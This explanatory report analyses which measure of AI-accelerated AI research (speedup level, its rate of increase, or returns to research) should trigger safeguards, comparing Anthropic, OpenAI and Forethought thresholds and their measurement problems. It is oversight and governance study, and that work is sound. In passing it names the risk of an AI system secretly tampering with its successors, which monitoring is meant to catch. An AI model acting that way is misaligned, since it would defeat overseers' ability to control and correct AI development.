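# Which measure of AI research speedup should trigger a warning: its level, its rate of increase or the returns to research

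## What are the speedup multiple, its rate of increase and the returns to research?

AI research speedup is how much faster AI progresses when AI systems help build the next ones. AI companies now try to measure it, and some of their research leaders want governments to monitor it too. One way to act on such a measurement is to agree in advance on a trigger, which is a threshold that starts a specified response, such as an outside audit or a pause, when a chosen quantity crosses it.

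The speedup multiple is the current pace of AI progress divided by a baseline pace, so a company at 2x makes two years of baseline progress in one year. The rate of increase is how fast that multiple is growing, in per cent a year. The returns to research are how much AI improves for a given increase in research effort, and they affect whether each improvement leads to a larger one. A single equation connects the three, and under it two companies can have the same multiple, or the same rate of increase, but very different returns.

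### AI as a research worker

Developing a large AI model means deciding which ideas to pursue, designing experiments, writing code, assembling data, running the training and analysing the results. At the start of 2025, people still wrote nearly all of the code at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. By May 2026, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code it approved, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in the roughly six months to August 2026.

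OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives comparable figures. In mid-August, AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) contributed 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour by OpenAI's research staff. Before June, the agents had contributed less than the staff. The company also reports that it has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to follow up. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

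None of these figures measures the speedup of AI progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, used standard economic models to estimate what this could mean for research. If the new code is as good as the old, a researcher's total output would more than double, but the gain would be well short of eightfold. Overall progress would speed up less than that, because it is also limited by computing power for experiments, though how much less is disputed. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed, or around 40x on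 Redwood's reading.

### Why settle the trigger beforehand

Chan and colleagues argue that a government that waits until the speedup is obvious before building safeguards will probably finish too late, because a strong feedback loop could compress years of AI progress into months, while legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build. They want governments to prepare the measures first and activate them as evidence comes in. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists possible measures such as careful monitoring, speed limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and enforced pauses at various levels of capability. OpenAI wants the law to make companies publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Pachocki has gone further and called for a voluntary slowdown together with mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how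 AI is accelerating its own work*.

Defining the quantity early also prevents disputes over whether a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability gains. On 10 November 2026 the company declared the threshold met, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a document dated one day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements need not contradict one another,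 because the first is partly a forecast, the second is about a single model, and the third is about the situation four months earlier. If a rule specifies "2x" but not what to measure, someone will have to make that choice when the stakes are highest.

AI research could speed up a good deal before AI takes over all of it, so a warning that waits for an event that obvious could come too late. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) faulted the company for overlooking the possibility of such an early speedup.

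There is also a practical reason, which is that the companies hold the evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. If a trigger needs data on staff, computing power and internal models, someone has to arrange access long before the measurement is needed. But a government that commits early may choose the wrong quantity. Chan and colleagues leave a precise working definition of an intelligence explosion to future work.

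### Capability, pace and change of pace

How capable AI is, how fast it is improving, and whether that improvement is speeding up are separate quantities, like a car's distance travelled, speed and acceleration. The speedup multiple compares two speeds, and only its rate of increase measures an ongoing change in speed.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives examples of most of these quantities. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 in April, both read off a graph. The pace of Anthropic's trend was 15.5 points a year up to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards. The ratio of those paces, 1.86, is a speedup multiple. These numbers don't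 include the multiple's rate of increase, which requires the multiple at two different dates. The multiple also depends heavily on where the baseline ends. If the break is one model later, at Opus 4.6, the multiple is 4.28.

Writers usually call nearly all of this "acceleration". Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, and describes a "90% acceleration" in April 2024, which is a ratio of two paces. Chan and colleagues, in their supplement, measure acceleration by the growth rate of software quality, which is the pace itself. Economists who write of "self-sustaining acceleration" mean a pace that keeps rising. The difference matters for a trigger because a lab whose pace rose by 90 per cent two years ago and has held steady since has a 90 per cent acceleration in Epoch AI's sense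 but a rate of increase of zero.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also expresses acceleration as a ratio. Its central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, a baseline given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). AP (2026) shortened this to twice as fast as a year ago, which is a different baseline. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current gain to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The multiple of 2 therefore includes every cause of faster progress, and AI's share has to be estimated separately.

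It is easier to see how these measures are related using algorithmic efficiency, A, than using a benchmark score. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define A as the inverse of the training compute (the computation used to make a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. If better methods let a company match last year's model with a third of the computation, A has tripled. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between that model's release in 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

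The growth rate of A is the pace of software progress. With Ȧ for the amount of improvement per unit of time, the pace is

g = Ȧ / A.

The pace g is a continuously compounding rate, so an efficiency that triples every year has a pace of ln 3, or about 1.1. The speedup multiple is m = g / g₀, where g₀ is the baseline pace. Because g₀ is fixed, m and g grow by the same percentage, so the rate of increase is ṁ/m = ġ/g.

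A multiple built on a capability index measures something slightly different, because an index also rises when companies train larger models. By the figures Cunningham and colleagues collect, tripling A at fixed compute adds about seven index points, while the usual four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds another nine or ten. More than half of an ordinary year's gain would then come from computing power. METR checked this for Anthropic and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup there.

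### What the returns measure

Research effort combines the work of human researchers, the computing power they use for experiments, and the computing power that runs AI researchers. The returns to research, r, are the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency per doubling of research effort. If efficiency doubles while effort quadruples, r is one half. Cunningham and colleagues make the rough assumption that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year in recent history, which makes r about 1.

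By itself, r measures how hard the research is. Whether a feedback loop gains strength also depends on how much of the effort AI supplies, so Cunningham and colleagues use the total elasticity, E. This is the percentage rise in Ȧ when A rises by 1 per cent, counting every path by which A feeds back.

E = d ln Ȧ / d ln A

In the baseline model, progress in research methods feeds back into later research in two ways. First, existing methods make new ones easier or harder to find, and in most industries economists have studied, they make new ones harder to find. Second, better methods produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research. E is the sum of these two effects.

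The threshold for E is 1 because the pace of progress is a ratio, Ȧ/A. Suppose A rises by 10 per cent. If Ȧ, the flow of improvements, rises by only 7 per cent, Ȧ/A falls and progress slows in proportional terms. If Ȧ rises by 12 per cent, the pace increases. When E stays above 1, progress keeps getting faster even if all outside inputs stay fixed, which is called self-sustaining acceleration. Outside inputs are the researchers, compute and data whose growth does not come from the feedback loop. Epidemiologists use a similar threshold of 1 for the number of people each case infects.

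If AI did all the research, and effort grew in proportion to efficiency, E would exceed 1 exactly when r did. While people still do part of the work, r can be above 1 even when E is below 1. Ord uses r for the exponent in his growth equation, which corresponds to E here, not to r. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the loop still below the self-sustaining point, but getting stronger.

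### The equation that connects them

Suppose the flow of improvements depends on efficiency and on the outside inputs, X, so that Ȧ = F(A, X). Dividing by A gives the pace, and taking logarithms gives

ln g = ln F(A, X) − ln A.

Now differentiate with respect to time. The last term grows at the rate g, by definition. The term before it grows for two reasons. A is rising at the rate g, which adds E × g, and the outside inputs are rising, which adds a push, x. To find x, take the growth rate of each outside input, multiply it by the percentage that 1 per cent more of that input adds to Ȧ, and sum over the inputs. The result is

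ġ/g = (E − 1)g + x,

or, in terms of the multiple,

ṁ/m = (E − 1)g₀m + x.

The left side is the rate of increase. The right side contains the level, the returns and the outside push, which is not one of the three candidates and could easily be left out of a trigger. Cunningham and colleagues take the same step in a technical box, but with total research effort in place of X. Their version becomes this one if that effort is split into the part AI supplies and the part that comes from outside. The equation holds at any given moment even if E changes over time.

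If three companies each triple their efficiency every year, their pace is 1.1. With a baseline of 0.55, each has a speedup multiple of 2.

| Total elasticity E | Outside push x, per year | Feedback term (E − 1)g | Rate of increase | Rate if outside inputs stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0% | −33% |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.33 | +17% | −33% |
| 1.2 | 0 | +0.22 | +22% | +22% |

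At the first company, ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI makes up for it, which alone would cut the pace by 33 per cent a year. The pace holds steady because growth in outside inputs exactly offsets this. Tripling staff and chips every year would have that effect if 1 per cent more of them added 0.3 per cent to the flow of improvements.

The second company has the same weak feedback but expands its outside inputs more than fivefold a year. Its pace is rising by 17 per cent a year, even though its returns are below the threshold. The pace eventually stops rising even if the expansion continues, because the drag grows with the pace. The drag offsets the expansion at a pace of about 1.67, and the multiple levels off near 3.

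The third company adds no outside inputs, and its pace rises by 22 per cent a year from feedback alone. If E stays at 1.2, this growth rate will reach 44 per cent by the time the pace has doubled.

A regulator who saw only the multiple could not tell these companies apart. The rate of increase would single out the first, but 17 and 22 per cent are close together, and an outside push of 0.55 instead of 0.50 would bring the second company to 22 per cent as well. Rearranging the equation gives the missing piece:

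E = 1 + (ġ/g − x) / g.

When the pace is 1.1 and rising by 17 per cent a year, E is above 1 only if the outside push is below 0.17. A regulator could not infer anything about the returns from the level or the rate without knowing how fast the company's staff, chips and data were growing for reasons other than AI, and how much that growth contributed.

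## What does a threshold on the current multiple measure?

The speedup multiple measures how much less time everyone outside the company now has to respond to AI progress. Safety tests, outside reviews and legislation take weeks or years however fast AI advances, so at 2x, twice as much AI progress happens before any of them ends. That is a good reason to watch the multiple, and AI companies have written it into their safety policies, though it doesn't show the returns to research or whether the pace is still rising.

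On 5 November 2026, for example, METR published its review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its mid-July models. If Anthropic was working at 2x, it made 32 weeks of baseline progress in the 16 weeks since mid-July. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note on company safety policies, gives other examples. A faster company may have to repeat its safety evaluations more often, its outside overseers have to decide sooner, and employees have less time to speak up if the company breaks its own rules.

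None of this depends on whether the speedup keeps growing. A company that reaches 2x and stays there still halves the time that others have to prepare for each advance.

A level is also easy to explain, because a legislator can understand "two years of progress in one year" without knowing any economics. In principle it is easy to check too, because it compares two rates of progress that have both already occurred, whereas the returns to research have to be estimated with a model.

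### The thresholds in company policies

Anthropic changed its threshold three times in 2026. It started with two thresholds, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The lower was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the upper was a dramatic acceleration in the rate of scaling. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced both with a single threshold. The company would treat that threshold as crossed once a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

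Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either progress in overall AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that it meant overall capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, therefore refers to "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It also drops the years 2018–2024 and compares the pace with what the company would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research.

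Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, is stricter. The company must "observe or expect" a pace that is double both the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions, as before, and the fastest pace it has seen without them, sustained over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, it must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will bring still greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could" do so. The threshold can also be met without any speedup multiple, if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

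Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also planned to make its internal search for ways around its safeguards better than its public bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed that work for its chemical and biological safeguards on 6 October, five weeks before it declared the threshold met. Protecting the models against theft by hostile states is only among the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The company plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development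 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The earlier policy required more. Williams and Freund note that the lower of the old thresholds required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and that the policy as a whole implied a pause if it could not. One of the company's reasons for changing this was that such severe consequences gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Any level that a company measures on itself has this problem, because the measurement is uncertain enough to leave room for judgement and severe consequences make it tempting to judge that the level hasn't been reached.

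OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set a much higher level. Its critical threshold for AI self-improvement included achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That is a multiple of 5. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to AI progress accelerating substantially from historical rates but gave no number.

### Forethought's 3x and 2x

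Forethought published its proposal in March 2025 as a rough note for discussion, but it is more specific about measurement than the company policies. It covers only software progress and uses 2020–23 as its baseline.

The danger level is AI that could bring software progress to 3x its previous pace. A company that used to halve its training requirement every 12 months would now halve it every four, reducing it eightfold in a year instead of twofold. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, but starting from a far more capable model. It expects that 3x would probably require AI that can automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks, and that progress could become much faster soon afterwards.

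The warning comes at 2x because 3x is already dangerous. A company reaches the threshold if it makes three years' worth of software progress, measured at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less. For a company that used to halve its training requirement every year, this means cutting that requirement eightfold within 18 months. Companies would measure their progress every two months. Forethought chose three years' worth of progress so that a short lucky streak would be less likely to set off the warning.

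The company must then judge whether AI plausibly caused the speedup. Forethought thinks this will be fairly obvious to the staff, but proposes randomised trials and surveys to settle doubts and let outsiders check the judgement. While the cause is unclear, the company should pause at least temporarily. If AI is very likely the cause, luck is a less plausible explanation, so a shorter test of one year of progress in six months is enough.

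After a warning, the company stops developing AI until it has the right protections. These include security that can withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, monitoring that would catch an AI system secretly tampering with its successors, and an outside body that must approve important decisions, including any to speed up capabilities.

The 18-month window delays the warning so much that it gives useful notice only when the acceleration is slow. Suppose the multiple starts at 1 and doubles every year. By the time a company has made three years of progress in 18 months, its average multiple over that period is 2, but its current multiple is about 3.2, already above the danger level of 3x. The six-month test gives a warning when the current multiple is about 2.4, four months before it reaches 3x. If the multiple instead takes two years to double, the 18-month test gives a warning at about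 2.6, some five months before 3x.

Forethought anticipated that the pace test would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, so it added an evaluation of what AI can do. A company might give a new model ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to complete five of them on its own could not speed up progress much. The evaluation only has to make it very implausible that a model could fail and still bring software progress to 3x, which doesn't require estimating the multiple. If a model passes but the company doubts that it would make much difference, the company can pause and try the model with a small group of employees. If it then decides to continue, it has to revisit the decision every month for six months and prepare a harder evaluation.

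This part of the proposal has become difficult to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that ruling out that a model had reached its older research threshold was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. By August, its best task-based evaluations had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models score so close to the maximum on a saturated evaluation that it can no longer rule out a sudden jump.

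### Which past pace to compare with

The thresholds with a number differ both in what has to speed up and in what they compare it with.

| Threshold | Multiple | What has to speed up | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 2x | AI progress, not further defined | 2018–2024 |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | 2x | Overall AI capabilities | Expected pace without significant AI contributions |
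| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 2x | Overall AI capabilities | The same, and also the fastest sustained pace seen without them |
| OpenAI, 2025 version | 5x | A generation of models | 2024 |
| Forethought, warning | 2x | Software progress | 2020–23 |
| Forethought, danger | 3x | Software progress | 2020–23 |

A historical baseline is fixed, and anyone with the data can calculate it. But a multiple measured against it includes every cause of faster progress, and it depends on the years chosen. The near-doubling in the pace of progress that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 began while people still wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code, so a baseline from before then could give the industry a multiple near 2x even if AI had contributed little to the speedup.

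The alternative baseline is an estimate of how fast progress would be today without AI's help. Comparing actual progress with this baseline isolates AI's contribution, but nobody can observe the baseline, and it changes over time. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index, but ideas have become harder to find and it would now gain only 6 without AI. If it actually gains 12, its speedup is 2x against the no-AI baseline but only 1.2x against the historical one. Suppose another company also used to gain 10 points a year, but an investment boom would have raised that to 16 even without AI. If it actually gains 20, its speedup is 2x against the historical baseline but only 1.25x against the no-AI one. Neither company would meet Anthropic's present threshold, which requires a doubling by both measures.

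Requiring both makes a false alarm less likely. It also raises the threshold whenever people achieve a long burst of progress without AI. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused its speedup in 2025. If that speedup had lasted three generations of models, it could have become the new baseline and raised the pace needed to cross the threshold.

If the aim is to protect the time available for oversight, the historical baseline is the better choice. A regulator whose review takes six months falls just as far behind whether the company's extra progress came from new data centres or from AI. So the need to protect that time is not a reason to require that AI be the cause. The reason for that requirement is to pick out the speedups most likely to continue by themselves.

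### Faster researchers and faster progress

The clarification in version 3.1 greatly changes where the threshold lies. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, a ninefold gain in all. Doubling the rate of progress means making two such gains in one year, or 81-fold. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three years' worth of tripling. Software progress must therefore reach three times its baseline rate for total progress to reach twice its baseline rate.

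On these assumptions, Anthropic's threshold and Forethought's danger level are the same except for their baselines. Forethought's warning would come earlier, when efficiency rises ninefold in a year and total progress is at 1.5x. If compute contributes more, software progress has to speed up more to double the total. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues collected, compute supplies more than half of an ordinary year's gain, so software progress would have to reach about 3.3x.

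Speeding up software progress by that much requires speeding up the researchers even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more, starting from software progress at 2x to 3x, a range that allows for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and she assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally, so the pace rises with the square root of each. Without more computing power, a pace of 2x to 3x then requires four to nine times as much labour.

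Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the labour needed to hold the new pace keeps growing. Cotra estimates that the necessary speedup would be perhaps 10x after several months at the faster pace, though she considers this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x. A tenfold speedup here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, since a large team cannot divide its work perfectly.

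Under the same assumptions, if AI doubled every researcher's speed, software progress would rise to about 1.4x and total progress to about 1.2x. If a rule confused researcher productivity with total progress, its 2x threshold would be triggered when society was losing only about a sixth of its preparation time, instead of half. Using the square root of researcher speed to estimate software progress is a simplification, and the gap between productivity and progress would be larger if labour were a poorer substitute for experiments. Doubling only coding speed would have a smaller effect, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

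### How Anthropic measures the pace

Anthropic's methods have changed along with its wording. According to METR, Anthropic based its February risk report on internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. In its May review, METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the level of risk. The survey had problems with its sample size and with the wording and detail of its questions, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

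The slope of a capability index measures the pace more directly. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and dividing the index's recent slope by its earlier slope gives a speedup multiple, at least for the kinds of task that benchmarks cover. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7x in one of Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents published with new models. It rose to about 1.9x when METR included recent internal models.

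So the choice of models alone can move the reading by a tenth, and other choices can move it further. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, as Lorica reports, and came to 1.4x when it included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

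Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The data that count against this reading come from inside the company, which weakens the claim that anyone can check a level against past progress.

A sharp threshold also gives small differences too much weight. In its public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the view that the threshold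 had not been crossed in July. With uncertainty this wide, 1.97 can't be reliably distinguished from 2.03, but only 2.03 would trigger the response.

An index is late as well, because a model's score appears only after the research behind it is complete. Anthropic acknowledged in a November filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until it had already happened. The words "observe or expect" in its policy partly remedy this by letting the company act on a forecast, as it did when it declared the threshold met that month. But forecasts are much harder to check, so in practice it is difficult for a threshold on the level to give early warning that outsiders can verify. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them, and Anthropic has not disclosed which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

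### The same level on a plateau and before a runaway

The main objection to a threshold on the level is that the same level can occur on a plateau or at the start of a runaway. All three companies in the earlier table are at 2x. The one with a total elasticity of 1.2 would reach 4x in a little over two years without adding staff or chips, while the one with a rate of increase of zero would still be at 2x.

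Anthropic's current wording deals with this by also requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. A company that was confident it had reached a plateau at 2x would therefore not meet the threshold. This added forecast means that the policy no longer tests only the level, and making the forecast requires judging the quantities that using a level was supposed to let people ignore.

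Someone who supports a plain level can reply that a plateau at 2x may need the same safeguards. In five years at that pace, a company makes ten years of baseline progress. Anthropic committed in version 3.0 of its policy to a risk report every three to six months, and six months at 2x brings a year of baseline progress. If Cotra is right that holding a faster pace takes ever more labour, and the human workforce grows no faster than before, AI also has to supply a growing share of the research just to keep the multiple at 2. Secure storage of the models, close monitoring of AI researchers and outside approval of major decisions would become more important on such a plateau.

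## What does a threshold on the rate of increase add?

The speedup multiple shows how fast AI is progressing now, but an institution that needs a year to act also has to know how fast AI will be progressing in a year. The multiple's rate of increase is the simplest guide to that, and it can show that little time is left to act while the multiple is still low. But the rate is much harder to measure than the multiple, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to self-improvement.

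### The time left before a dangerous level

Suppose the multiple is now m, the level that a regulator considers dangerous is D, and the rate of increase stays constant at s. The multiple then grows exponentially and reaches the danger level after

T = ln(D/m) / s.

T is the warning time a trigger gives if it fires today. The rate s is continuously compounded, so a multiple that doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or 69 per cent a year.

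Suppose the danger level is a 10x speedup, at which a year of baseline progress takes about five weeks, and the government needs a year to pass a rule. A company at 1.5x is well below the danger level and below every threshold in the company policies.

| Multiple doubles every | Rate of increase, per year | Time from 1.5x to 10x | Rule takes effect | Multiple at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
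| 2 years | 35% | 5.5 years | 4.5 years early | 2.1x |
| 1 year | 69% | 2.7 years | 1.7 years early | 3x |
| 6 months | 139% | 16 months | 4 months early | 6x |
| 3 months | 277% | 8 months | 4 months late | 24x |

A regulator who watched only the level would see 1.5x in every row. Lowering the threshold on the level would not solve the problem. To leave a year before 10x, the threshold would have to be 5x if the multiple doubles yearly, but about 0.6x, which is slower than baseline progress, if it doubles every three months. The same change in doubling time cuts the time between Forethought's 2x warning and its 3x danger level from seven months to less than two.

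The rate of increase that justifies an alarm also depends on the level. Suppose responding takes a year and the danger level is 10x. At 1.5x, an alarm is justified only if a company's speedup doubles every 4.4 months or less, while at 5x, doubling in a year is enough. A fixed threshold on the rate alone would therefore be too sensitive at low levels or not sensitive enough at high ones.

The formula also assumes that the rate of increase stays constant, which it often won't. Two of the companies in the first section were at 2x, with rates of increase of 17 and 22 per cent a year. The first levels off near 3x and never reaches 10x, though the formula predicts that it will in 9.5 years. The second, whose growth feeds on itself, reaches 10x in 3.6 years rather than the predicted 7.3. The formula also overestimates the time in a calculation by Chan and colleagues, which assumes that AI does all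 the research, that training efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months, and that each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The pace rises tenfold in about 17 months, but its initial rate of increase is roughly 72 per cent a year, from which the formula would predict 3.2 years. The warning time is therefore least reliable when growth feeds on itself, which is the case people worry about most, and there the formula predicts more time than is really left.

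The rate of increase can be easier to agree on than the level. Two people using different historical baselines might get different readings, one rising from 1.5x to 1.8x and the other from 3x to 3.6x, but both would find growth of 20 per cent. Any error that inflates every reading by the same proportion cancels out. This doesn't help if the baseline is an estimate of progress without AI, because that estimate changes over time. Working out how much time is left also still requires the level.

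### Subtracting one uncertain number from another

Errors that differ from one reading to the next do not cancel when growth is calculated. Suppose a company measures 1.5x and then 1.8x, and each reading is uncertain by 20 per cent. The first could be anything from 1.2x to 1.8x and the second from about 1.4x to 2.2x, so the change in the multiple could be anything from a 20 per cent fall to an 80 per cent rise. If 20 per cent is one standard error (the typical size of a random error) and the two errors are independent, the growth between the readings has a standard error of about 28 percentage points, and there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the multiple fell.

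Error in the estimated rate makes the warning time even less certain. If the readings are three months apart, the best estimate of the rate is 73 per cent a year, which leaves 2.4 years before the multiple reaches 10x. If the rate is one standard error higher, 11 months are left. If it is one standard error lower, the multiple is shrinking and never reaches 10x.

Measuring the rate of increase from a capability index means taking differences twice, first to get the pace and then the change in pace. Anthropic reports 95 per cent intervals for its own version of the Epoch index that are 9 points wide in the Claude Opus 5 system card and 11 points wide in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points. Suppose a company has three such scores, half a year apart, with independent errors. The middle score is used to calculate both paces, so if it is too high,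 the first pace comes out too fast and the second too slow. The change in pace then has a standard error of about 12 points a year, compared with Anthropic's pace of 15.5 points a year before late 2025.

Even the choice of where to split the data can determine whether the multiple appears to have risen or fallen. In April, Anthropic calculated multiples from 1.86x to 4.3x, depending on the breakpoint. METR's central estimate in October was about 2x, which is slightly above the lowest April figure and less than half the highest.

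More capable models may make this harder, because the index needs benchmarks difficult enough to separate them. Anthropic said that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the error on the model's score. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

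### A longer window

Comparing readings taken further apart reduces the error in the measured rate. With the same 20 per cent errors, the standard error of the yearly rate is 113 percentage points for readings three months apart, 28 for a year and 14 for two years. But a two-year comparison gives the average rate over that period, so it only partly reflects a recent change. Suppose a company's multiple stays at 1.5x for eighteen months and then doubles every three months for six months, reaching 6x. Its average rate over the two years is one doubling a year, and at that rate it would take almost nine more months to reach 10x, whereas at its current rate it would take about two.

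METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, shows how long it can take to confirm that growth has sped up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months and noted that the doubling time might have dropped to between three and five months in 2024. The faster trend was based on six data points. Only a later update, with models from 2025, confirmed it, with a doubling time of about three and a half months.

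Even then, knowing that the pace had risen did not reveal whether it was still rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. Three of the measures showed acceleration, and the best fit for those was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. The pace along a straight line is constant, so its rate of increase is zero. But several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, and on those the pace is still increasing. About a year and a half after the first reasoning models, the data could not show whether there was a continuing increase that a trigger could detect.

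A further delay comes before any window begins. Anthropic points out that the steeper slope up to Mythos Preview could reflect only the help of earlier models, because Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor.

### Small beginnings and high plateaus

A quantity that starts near zero can multiply many times and still be small. The share of Anthropic's research that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose 26-fold in about six months to 26 per cent, but it can't quadruple from there because it can't exceed 100 per cent. The speedup multiple is less prone to this problem because it starts near 1, though annualising a short rise can still make it look dramatic. A rise from 1x to 1.2x in two months is a threefold increase at a yearly rate, but a company working at 1.2x gains only about two extra months of progress a year.

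Surveys of Anthropic's staff show both problems. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February researchers said Claude Opus 4.6 made them 2x as productive at the median and 2.5x at the mean. Two months later, the figure for Mythos Preview was 4x, this time a geometric mean. Todd puts the growth at around 16-fold a year, based on the rise from 2.5x to 4x, but starting from the median of 2x gives 64-fold. He doubts the level, though, and cites an estimate that the true gain in labour productivity was about 1.6x, enough to speed up overall progress by only 1.2x.

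The rate of increase drops to zero once the speedup stops rising, however high the speedup is. This could well happen if computing power is limited. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models research as a combination of AI labour and computing power that substitute poorly for each other. With computing power fixed, adding AI labour moves the pace of research towards a ceiling. If that ceiling were 10x, a company near it would make ten years of baseline progress every year with a rate of increase near zero. A trigger based only on the rate would miss this speedup unless it fired while the pace was still rising.

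### Other reasons for a rising multiple

The cause of a speedup matters more for a threshold on its rate of increase than for one on its level. The warning time comes from projecting the rate forward, and many of the things that raise the rate soon run out.

Todd thinks an unusually large training run is one of the likelier explanations for the jump at Mythos Preview. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can get future gains sooner by training a much larger model, but it can't keep enlarging its models at that rate. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's longer speedup, though it needed access to the company's data to do so.

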